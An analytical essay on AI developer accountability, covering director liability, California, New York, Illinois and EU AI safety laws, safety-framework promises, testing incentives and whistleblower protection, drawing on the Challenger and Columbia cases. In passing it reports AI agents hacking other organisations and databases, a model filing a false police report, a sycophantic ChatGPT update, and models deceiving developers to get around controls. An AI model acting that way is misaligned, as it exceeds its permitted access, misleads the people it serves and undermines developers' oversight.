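Suing directors for failing to oversee their company became less difficult in 2019, when the Delaware Supreme Court let a case by shareholders of Blue Bell Creameries go ahead in *Marchand v. Barnhill*. The Texas ice cream company had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had been getting reports of listeria in the factories, but the board had no committee on food safety and no regular time for discussing it. The court reasoned that food safety was "mission critical" to a company that made only ice cream, so the directors had to make a good-faith effort to monitor it themselves.

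Boeing's shareholders used the same argument after the two 737 MAX crashes. They alleged that no board committee had been responsible for the safety of Boeing's aircraft, and that after the first crash the directors had worried more about publicity than about whether the plane was safe. In 2021 a Delaware judge let the claim against the directors proceed, calling the first crash a red flag they had ignored. The case settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

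Model safety is surely as critical to an AI developer as controlling listeria is to an ice cream company. OpenAI's board already has a safety committee, so a shareholder would probably have to show that a specific warning reached the directors and that they knowingly did nothing. For example, nothing published so far shows that the directors heard about the agents' message board in May 2026.

These suits do little for victims, because any money goes to the company. Delaware judges have also been much more willing to blame directors when a company broke the law than when it took a foolish business risk. That second limit matters less now, because since January 2026 a developer that ignores its own safety framework has been breaking California law as well as a promise.

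### The new laws on advanced AI

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) requires large AI developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. It covers developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than 10^26 calculations. New York's rewritten RAISE Act (New York State Senate, 2026) and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315 (Illinois General Assembly), closely follow the California law. The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses such a risk.

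| | Main duties | What starts the clock | Deadline for reporting | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53), since January 2026 | Publish and follow a framework; publish summaries of risk assessments with each new model | Discovering a critical safety incident | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York (RAISE Act), from 1 January 2027 | Much the same, plus a statement of who owns the company | Deciding that an incident has happened, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it has | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
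| Illinois (SB 315), from 1 January 2027 | Incident reports from 2027; framework and yearly independent audit from 2028 | Learning facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act, with fines from August 2026 | Test models; assess and reduce systemic risks | Learning of a serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

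All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the developer must then tell a suitable authority such as the police. Only the state attorney general can sue for the main penalties. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every ten minutes, while 3 per cent of its revenue would be $1.5 billion.

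When a company must report an incident depends partly on how the law words the event that starts the deadline. Suppose a team learns on 1 March that a model has caused an incident, but the responsible committee does not reach that conclusion until 20 March. New York and Illinois would require a report by 4 March. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident only on 20 March, which would give it until 4 April. The rule in New York and Illinois is better because a company can't extend the deadline by postponing the committee's meeting.

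All three laws define a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a realised catastrophic risk also counts, meaning more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The only category that doesn't require actual harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, and this counts only if it materially increases the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

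OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would probably have to fit that last category, and lawyers could dispute whether it did. According to the California State Assembly, legislators narrowed some of the categories to incidents that cause harm while SB 53 was moving through the legislature. This was a mistake, because it excludes most near misses, which let regulators learn of a danger before it hurts anyone.

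The state laws also don't cover Adam Raine's death or the Tumbler Ridge shooting, because both fall below the threshold for a catastrophe. Ordinary lawsuits remain the main remedy for harms on that scale.

### Must a developer act, or only report?

SB 53 requires a developer to write a framework describing how it will reduce catastrophic risks, and to follow it. The developer therefore decides how strong its duty to act is. Releasing a dangerous model breaks the law if the framework commits the company to withholding it, but a company that committed only to considering the matter carefully may release the model once it has done so.

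New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the first version of RAISE, would have gone further. It forbade developers to deploy a model if this would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm" and required them to keep test results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. It set fines of up to $10 million, rising to $30 million for later violations. It would also have covered the Hugging Face break-in much more clearly, because its list of incidents included a model acting on its own without a user's request, if this was evidence of increased danger.

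The rewrite removed all of this. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Governor Kathy Hochul's objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Her objection was reasonable, since nobody has agreed how much risk from an AI model is unreasonable. But negligence law has long relied on the word "reasonable", and juries manage to apply it. The legislature could have kept the ban and let regulators fill in the details.

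EU law comes closest to imposing a duty to act, because it requires developers to reduce systemic risks as well as assess them. The European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, though it has had its enforcement powers for only a few months. Developers that sign the voluntary code also agree to go ahead with a model only if they themselves judge its systemic risks acceptable. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) links to a report that the EU's AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about agents that hacked other organisations, and that legal experts disagree about whether the law applies.

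All three American laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. A company that told the public its model was safe, despite having a bad test result on file, would have trouble meeting that exception. It could still publish an honest summary of the result and launch the model the same day.

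### The suit to stop frontier AI

On 12 November 2026, four non-profit groups filed suit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division, seeking limits that legislatures had not imposed. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), they also want to stop AI systems from autonomously directing research into such systems.

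The groups rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets people sue over business practices that break other laws. They list five such practices, including deploying systems that hack other people's computers and building AI that improves itself. They also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, a harm to the health or comfort of the whole community. Californian cities and counties won a nuisance case against lead paint makers, and in 2017 an appeal court upheld most of the ruling because the companies had promoted the paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous.

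Knowledge is therefore central to the new suit too. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026) summarises the allegation as knowingly creating catastrophic risks, and much of the evidence for it comes from the companies' own leaders. The Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs cite Altman's 2015 statement that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" and Amodei's estimate of about a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly". Anthropic also told investors, days before it went public, that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

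These remarks show that the companies take the danger seriously, but they are weak evidence about any particular product. The estimate of a 25 per cent chance that the future goes badly, for instance, is not a finding about Claude. The recent incidents are better evidence because they involve existing systems. The complaint describes, among other incidents, OpenAI agents getting into an Australian government health database and an Anthropic model sending a false report to the Philadelphia police.

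Treating frank warnings as confessions could also discourage companies from giving them. Meyer compares AI developers to the tobacco companies, whose executives knew that smoking was dangerous and worked to hide it. AI executives have spoken publicly about the danger, at least when it comes to extinction. If a court stopped their work because of those statements, company lawyers would tell executives to say less. Still, a company can't meet its duty by warning people and then carrying on exactly as before. The fairest approach is for a judge to treat a general warning as proof that the company had reason to look for specific dangers, and then ask how hard it looked.

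The suit has other problems. Private groups can sue under this law only if they have lost money or property themselves, although California courts sometimes count staff time spent fighting the practice as such a loss. A judge may also think that stopping a whole industry is a job for legislators. As of 13 November, no court had ruled, no company had filed a response, and Meta had declined to comment.

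Like the four groups, several states have asked courts to restrict AI development. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Florida asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that the request is still pending. In October, eight more states sued OpenAI over harm to users, seeking financial penalties and an order against self-improving AI unless the company can ensure that the AI shares human values. According to Bot Mutiny, a different suit accuses some of the same developers of illegally agreeing to slow down.

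### What developers promise to do after a bad result

SB 53 makes whatever a developer's framework contains enforceable, so the wording of these frameworks now matters legally. Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI will not release a model with High capability until its safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, and a model with Critical capability needs safeguards even during development. But OpenAI may lower these requirements if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It must then announce the change, judge that the overall risk will not rise meaningfully, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

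Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 leaves more to judgement. If a model reaches a dangerous level of capability, the company may release it once an internal body has decided that the remaining risk is acceptable. In its first framework, from February 2025, Meta promised the most drastic response, which was to stop developing a model that crossed its critical threshold. However, a model crossed that threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe and Meta could not reduce the risk, so Meta would rarely, if ever, have to stop.

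Anthropic now commits more firmly to publishing information, such as risk reports and some outside reviews, than to taking action. In February 2026 it gave up its general commitment to pause, and it now promises a delay only if it is clearly ahead of its competitors.

### When may a company take back a promise?

Anthropic worried about leaving the least careful developers to set the pace. It also argued that no company could implement some of the strongest safeguards in its old policy on its own. Critics such as Zvi Mowshowitz, who object to Anthropic keeping pace with competitors, could add that a promise to pause matters only when competitors are close behind, since a company with no rivals gives up little by waiting.

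If I promise to drive you to the airport, you can release me from the promise. Nobody can release a company from a promise to the public in this way. It would be absurd for such promises to last forever, so the company must be allowed to change them for good reasons. A good reason has to concern the promise's purpose. If Anthropic promised to pause in order to make the world safer, and discovers that pausing would make the world more dangerous, keeping the promise would defeat its purpose. Expense is not a good reason, because the promise was meant to bind the company even when keeping it was expensive.

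Barkett and colleagues' test for drift is too simple to judge Anthropic's decision to loosen its rules with its competitors in mind. The test seems to count against Anthropic, but what competitors do affects what a pause would achieve. Still, a company that wanted to escape a burdensome promise would give the same explanation.

The timing of a change offers better evidence. A company should change its promise before it needs the change. Anthropic says it did this, but it was already finding it hard to rule out that its latest model could automate entry-level research, so it had some indication that it would need the change.

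People who relied on the old promise also deserve something in its place. Some employees may have joined Anthropic because of it, and some legislators may have thought it made strict laws unnecessary. The risk reports and outside reviews are a partial replacement, because they make it easier to see what the company is doing, but they don't limit what it does. On balance, Anthropic was entitled to reconsider the promise, but it should have offered a firmer limit in return, such as a level of risk above which it would stop regardless of what its competitors did.

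Revising a promise is more honest than making one without intending to keep it. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on AI safety. Meyer, citing the New Yorker, writes that the team got between 1 and 2 per cent, and that Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, said the larger figure had "never been realistic". If this account is right, nothing had changed to justify breaking the pledge, and OpenAI should not have made it.

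SB 53 does little to stop developers from weakening their safety frameworks or keeping them vague. A developer may weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Because a developer can be fined for breaking a strict promise but not for making a vague one, the law gives cautious lawyers a reason to remove firm commitments.

### Is it safer not to know?

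The same problem affects testing. A company that tests more learns more about its faults, and everything it learns can turn up in court.

Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of a hidden fault that would injure people and lead to $100 million in compensation. A $1 million test would certainly find the fault, and engineers could repair it for $10 million. A developer that tests and repairs any fault it finds has an expected cost of $1.5 million, since there is only a 5 per cent chance that it will need the repair. A developer that tests but would launch even if it found the fault might owe, say, another $300 million in punitive damages if the fault exists, which would bring its expected cost to $21 million.

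A developer that never tests expects to pay $5 million if courts always hold it liable for faults it should have found. If they hold it liable only a fifth of the time, it expects to pay $1 million, and not testing becomes the cheapest choice. With these numbers, testing saves money only if courts hold such developers liable more than 30 per cent of the time.

The law already discourages companies from staying ignorant of dangers, to some extent. In *Borel v. Fibreboard*, a 1973 asbestos case, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert and said they had a duty to test their products. Courts also usually refuse to treat repairs made after an accident as proof of earlier negligence, so that fear of liability doesn't deter companies from making them. OpenAI's stricter monitoring since July should benefit from this rule. But no equally reliable rule protects a worrying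 test result from before an accident, which is the record a lawyer worried about liability would least want the company to have.

In 2006 a federal judge found that tobacco companies had for years had a gentlemen's agreement not to study the health effects of smoking in their own laboratories. AI developers do a lot of testing and publish much of it, so nothing comparable seems to have happened on a large scale. But OpenAI released the update that made ChatGPT flatter its users without requiring it to pass a test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the danger.

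Some proposals would give developers more reason to avoid looking for dangers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would protect developers from liability for critical harms that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Because recklessness requires awareness of the risk, a developer that deliberately avoided finding out about a danger might escape liability under such a law, even though one that tested for the danger and misjudged the result could be held liable.

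A legal duty to test is the most direct remedy, because failing to test is then an offence. The EU has such a duty, while the three American states mostly let developers decide what to test for. But if the law sets a fixed list of tests, companies will run only those. Regulators would have to keep the list up to date and add a general duty to follow up dangers that a company's own staff have raised.

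Developers would be somewhat less afraid to report dangers to the government if the law protected their reports. California, New York and Illinois already exempt incident reports from public records laws, and employees who report dangers also get some protection. Legislators could go further and stop claimants from using the report itself in court. But they should not protect the underlying facts, because a company could then keep its worst finding out of court by putting it in a report.

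Neither remedy works unless someone checks that developers comply. Illinois will be the first state to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). From 2028, developers must give auditors the access they reasonably need, including to unredacted documents, and must publish the auditor's report within 30 days, with redactions where necessary. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the developer chooses the auditor, who may want to be hired again the next year. The auditor also checks only whether the developer has followed the law and its own framework, not whether the framework is adequate.

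An audit would be most useful if it covered the safety tests a company chose not to run. The Illinois law requires auditors to assess a developer's internal controls in detail, so they should be entitled to ask for a list of every safety test that staff proposed and managers rejected, with the reasons. A company that kept no such list would at least have to explain why, since keeping one would do little harm to a company with good reasons for its decisions.

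## What is owed to employees who raise the alarm?

Much of a developer's internal safety evidence begins as one employee's worry, and the company loses that evidence if the employee keeps quiet. An auditor, for example, can't find a safety test that managers rejected if no employee was willing to propose it.

If employees are afraid to report a danger, their company has a poor excuse when it later says that nobody told it. Boisjoly, Curtis and Mellican argue in *Roger Boisjoly and the Challenger Disaster* that managers who discourage bad news become "instruments of their own ignorance". A subordinate can hide a danger from an attentive manager, so Feynman went too far in saying that "the guy at the top" should never have the excuse that nobody told him. But a manager who punished the last person to bring bad news is partly to blame for not hearing the next warning.

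### Roger Boisjoly's year of warnings

Roger Boisjoly had been warning about the O-rings for a year before he argued against launching Challenger. In January 1985 he inspected the boosters from a cold launch and found blackened grease between the seals, a sign that hot gas had got past the first one. In laboratory tests that March, an O-ring lost contact with its sealing surface for 2.4 seconds at 75 degrees Fahrenheit and for ten minutes at 50 degrees.

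Boisjoly took this to his superiors and to NASA, and in July he wrote to the vice president of engineering at Morton Thiokol. The company set up a team of five full-time engineers, out of the 2,500 people it had working on the shuttle. One member wrote a memo that began "HELP!" and complained of constant delays. In October NASA had Boisjoly describe the joints to about 130 outside experts but forbade him to tell them how urgent the problem was.

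After the disaster, Boisjoly gave his memos to the presidential commission and contradicted his general manager's testimony. Thiokol took him off its investigation team the next day. It later gave him a title in the seal redesign but kept him away from the work, and a senior executive scolded him for "airing the company's dirty laundry". The commission's chairman told Thiokol it should be promoting such people. The company nominally gave him his old job back, but his position became untenable and he went on extended sick leave that July.

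Much of this comes from Boisjoly's own speeches and testimony. (Russell Boisjoly, who co-wrote the article, is a different person, a professor of finance.) But the memos predate the accident, so he did not invent his warnings afterwards. He said he would testify again, even knowing what it would do to his career.

### Why Rodney Rocha did not press send

In *Accident Case Study of Organizational Silence & Communication Breakdown*, a presentation for NASA, Rodney Rocha (2011) tries to explain why people in his position keep quiet. He co-chaired the team assessing the debris strike on Columbia, and he recalls that nobody would tell the team whom it reported to. Engineers had learned not to e-mail senior managers. Some people shouted or used phrases like "You're not a team player." Others discounted his warnings because they thought he exaggerated, which he calls the "Rocha filter". Some engineers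 felt their job was over once managers had accepted a risk. Rocha disagreed, because he had signed the statement that the shuttle was ready to fly and did not think his duty ended at launch.

He told Levin (2008), in *The Insider Who Knew*, that his finger "hovered over the send key" before he decided against sending his protest to senior managers. He felt alone and "kind of crazy". He also said nothing at a large management meeting eight days into the flight, according to a lecture from HSTalks. When a television interviewer asked him why, he answered, "I just couldn't do it", and explained that Linda Ham was far above him.

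Rocha did a lot before he stopped. He asked for pictures and, according to his 2011 account, had a colleague approach the flight director, then learned that managers considered the matter closed. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recorded that he turned down an offer to try the flight director's department. He may have done both at different times.

Rocha should probably have sent the e-mail, since seven lives were at stake and the likely consequence for him was a reprimand. He told Levin that he regretted not having "broken the door down", or words close to that. He also thinks his team missed a simple calculation, which would have shown that the foam hit with thousands of pounds of force, more than the front of the wing could bear. That result would have been far more persuasive than a request for pictures. But Rocha is much less to blame than the managers, who had the power to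 get the pictures and had made it unpleasant to ask for them. The risk of a reprimand was also real. McBride-Wright, in *Not Safe Enough to Stay Silent*, quotes him as telling an audience that NASA had accused him of insubordination during his career.

### What an employee owes

An employee who discovers a serious danger should at least tell someone who can deal with it. If that fails, the employee should go higher, in writing and preferably with colleagues. Rocha warns that organisations tend to "kill the (lone) messenger", and says going as a group worked well when NASA later assessed the hazards of a possible rescue flight. At OpenAI, 394 employees also acted as a group by signing a petition called Pacing the Frontier.

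Resigning ends an employee's part in the work, but by itself it warns nobody and leaves the company with one fewer critic. Resigning is more useful if the employee then speaks out. Jacob Coxon, for example, left Anthropic in September 2026 and was due to testify to New York's city council the next month, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

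Speaking out can cost employees a lot of money. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. People have less of a duty to speak when it would cost them that much. But a company that makes speaking out so expensive can hardly complain that its former staff did not warn anyone.

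### When to go outside the company

In 1981 the philosopher Richard De George, writing about the Ford Pinto, set out what became the standard conditions for whistleblowing. Engineers may go public if a product threatens serious harm and they have told their superiors, then tried every route inside the company, up to the board. They have a duty to do so only if they also have documents that would convince an impartial observer and strong evidence that going public will prevent the harm.

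Boisjoly had about twelve hours on the night before the Challenger launch. That was too little time to try every internal route, and an emergency surely excuses skipping some of them, so he would have been entitled to call a newspaper. But he had little reason to think a call would stop the launch, so under De George's conditions he had no duty to make one.

The philosopher Michael Davis pointed out in 1996 that Boisjoly's later testimony is a problem for De George. The testimony could not save the astronauts, yet Boisjoly was plainly right to give it. Davis suggests that people should speak out when keeping quiet would make them complicit in wrongdoing. For Boisjoly, that meant correcting his employer's account of the decision.

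The demand for convincing documents is also too strict. Rocha could not have proved that Columbia was damaged, because managers had refused his request for pictures of the shuttle. If whistleblowers needed proof, an organisation could make whistleblowing unjustified by refusing to investigate. Employees should need only a good reason to think someone ought to investigate.

How good a reason an employee needs for raising the alarm depends on who receives the warning. Even a good test can produce mostly false alarms, so if an engineer told a newspaper about every flagged model, people would soon stop listening. A false alarm does much less damage when it goes to a regulator who can check it quietly.

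Some secrecy is also justified. An employee can leave out the recipe when reporting that a chatbot explains how to make poison gas, but vague warnings are easy to dismiss. In 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised them for giving few details. Confidential reporting to officials would partly solve this problem, because employees could include the details.

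It is harder to say whether an OpenAI employee should have called the police in the Tumbler Ridge case if the company's leaders refused to. The possible harm was grave, and some employees had reportedly urged the leaders to make the call. But the messages they had seen may not have included a target or a date, and nearly everyone who alarms a reviewer is harmless. If every worried reviewer could override the company, the most anxious one would set the threshold for reporting, and users would lose much of their privacy. A reviewer who sincerely thought the threat credible would still have been justified in calling, but it is hard to say that every such reviewer had a duty to. Telling a regulator that the company's threshold was too high would have been easier to justify, because it would not have identified any user.

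### Devin Kim's suit against xAI

Devin Kim joined xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, in 2024 and soon rose to a leading position. In June 2026 he sued xAI and its parent, SpaceX, for retaliation and wrongful discharge. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), Kim alleges that Elon Musk wanted proper safety testing but that Kim's supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, rejected his proposals. Kim says Ba abruptly fired him in September 2025, just before he was to present on safety to the company's leaders.

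The companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment, so the public had only Kim's version when he filed. By then he was president of the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns on these risks. The timing of the dismissal is suspicious but does not show why Ba acted. Messages about Kim's performance from before anyone scheduled the presentation would help settle the question. If Kim is right, the dismissal kept a warning from leaders who wanted to hear it, and Ba would be more to blame than they were for anything they failed to learn.

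### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found breaches of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes the company as insisting that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specifics (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

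The researchers gave their side in an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Each has a different explanation:

- **Korbak** was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He says the company told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR.
- **Balesni** was working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He says that he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
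- **Wang** had access to an executive's e-mail for recruiting. She says that she had asked the IT department to remove it, opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

The dismissed employees also deny leaking a story about one of OpenAI's models to the press. They fear that their dismissals have frightened their former colleagues, and that OpenAI may use the dismissals as a reason to give outside evaluators less access.

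Safety researchers handle some of a developer's most sensitive material, and their work does not entitle them to ignore confidentiality rules. OpenAI calls its policies clear, but the letter says those for the Hugging Face investigation "were being developed in real time". If the letter is right, OpenAI may have dismissed Korbak for guessing wrongly about an unsettled rule. Wang's case looks less like retaliation for safety work, because the reason she was given concerned an executive's e-mail, not outside evaluators. On her account, though, dismissal was a harsh response to an accident she had reported herself.

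The written policies in force in September and the investigators' findings would probably settle much of this. OpenAI may have legal reasons not to publish them, but it has less reason to withhold them from the board's safety committee or to refuse the researchers a written explanation. Even a justified dismissal will frighten other employees if they can't tell which rule their colleague broke.

### What the law protects

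Ordinary American whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, as Sayidali and colleagues point out, but many of the dangers that AI employees worry about are legal. This may explain why Kim's complaint says that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" unlawful acts. Newer rules go further, though each leaves gaps:

| | Whom it protects | What they can report | Who can receive the report | Main gaps |
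|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, or colleagues who can investigate | Contractors, most other staff, smaller harms, the press |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, extended to the AI Act in August 2026 | Workers, contractors, job applicants and former staff | Breaches of listed EU laws | The company or the authorities; the public in limited cases | Dangers that break none of those laws |
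| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act, proposed in 2025 | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, serious security lapses, or a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger | Managers, regulators, law enforcement or Congress | The press; Congress has not been shown to have passed it |

SB 53 did not help Kim, who lost his job before it took effect. It would also have done little for an OpenAI reviewer who wanted to report the Tumbler Ridge killer, because eight victims are too few to meet the law's definition of a catastrophe. The law's list of people to whom employees can report also omits outside evaluators such as METR, although developers increasingly rely on them to find problems. Legislators should add evaluators that the developer has invited in, since they can already handle confidential material.

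The federal proposal would cover more people than SB 53 and would not require a catastrophe on the same scale. In August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to expand and pass such protections. The EU's rules offer the most protection to people who go public. They apply when the authorities have failed to act in time, or when the person reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger.

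Proving retaliation is difficult under any of these rules. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. SB 53 makes such cases easier for the employees it covers. Once they show that their report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

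### What companies promise their own staff

SB 53 also requires large developers to let covered employees report dangers anonymously. The company must update the employee on its investigation every month and report to its directors every quarter. The quarterly reports make it harder for directors to claim later that they weren't told.

The reporting policies at OpenAI and Anthropic cover more employees but depend on the companies to enforce them. They apply to breaches of the companies' safety frameworks, so they may not cover a worry about a chatbot's effect on one teenager. OpenAI should also state clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups, as the dismissed researchers ask.

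A reporting channel does little good if people stop trusting it. After the loss of Columbia, NASA introduced anonymous forms at management meetings and a way to appeal to the head of the agency. But by 2011 Rocha thought managers invited dissent less than they had just after the accident, and that an engineer had to be "quite assertive" to be heard.

Managers can make dissent easier by asking each engineer for an opinion before they decide. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, remembered wondering on the night before the Challenger launch whether he would have the courage to say no if his managers asked him, but the managers polled only one another.
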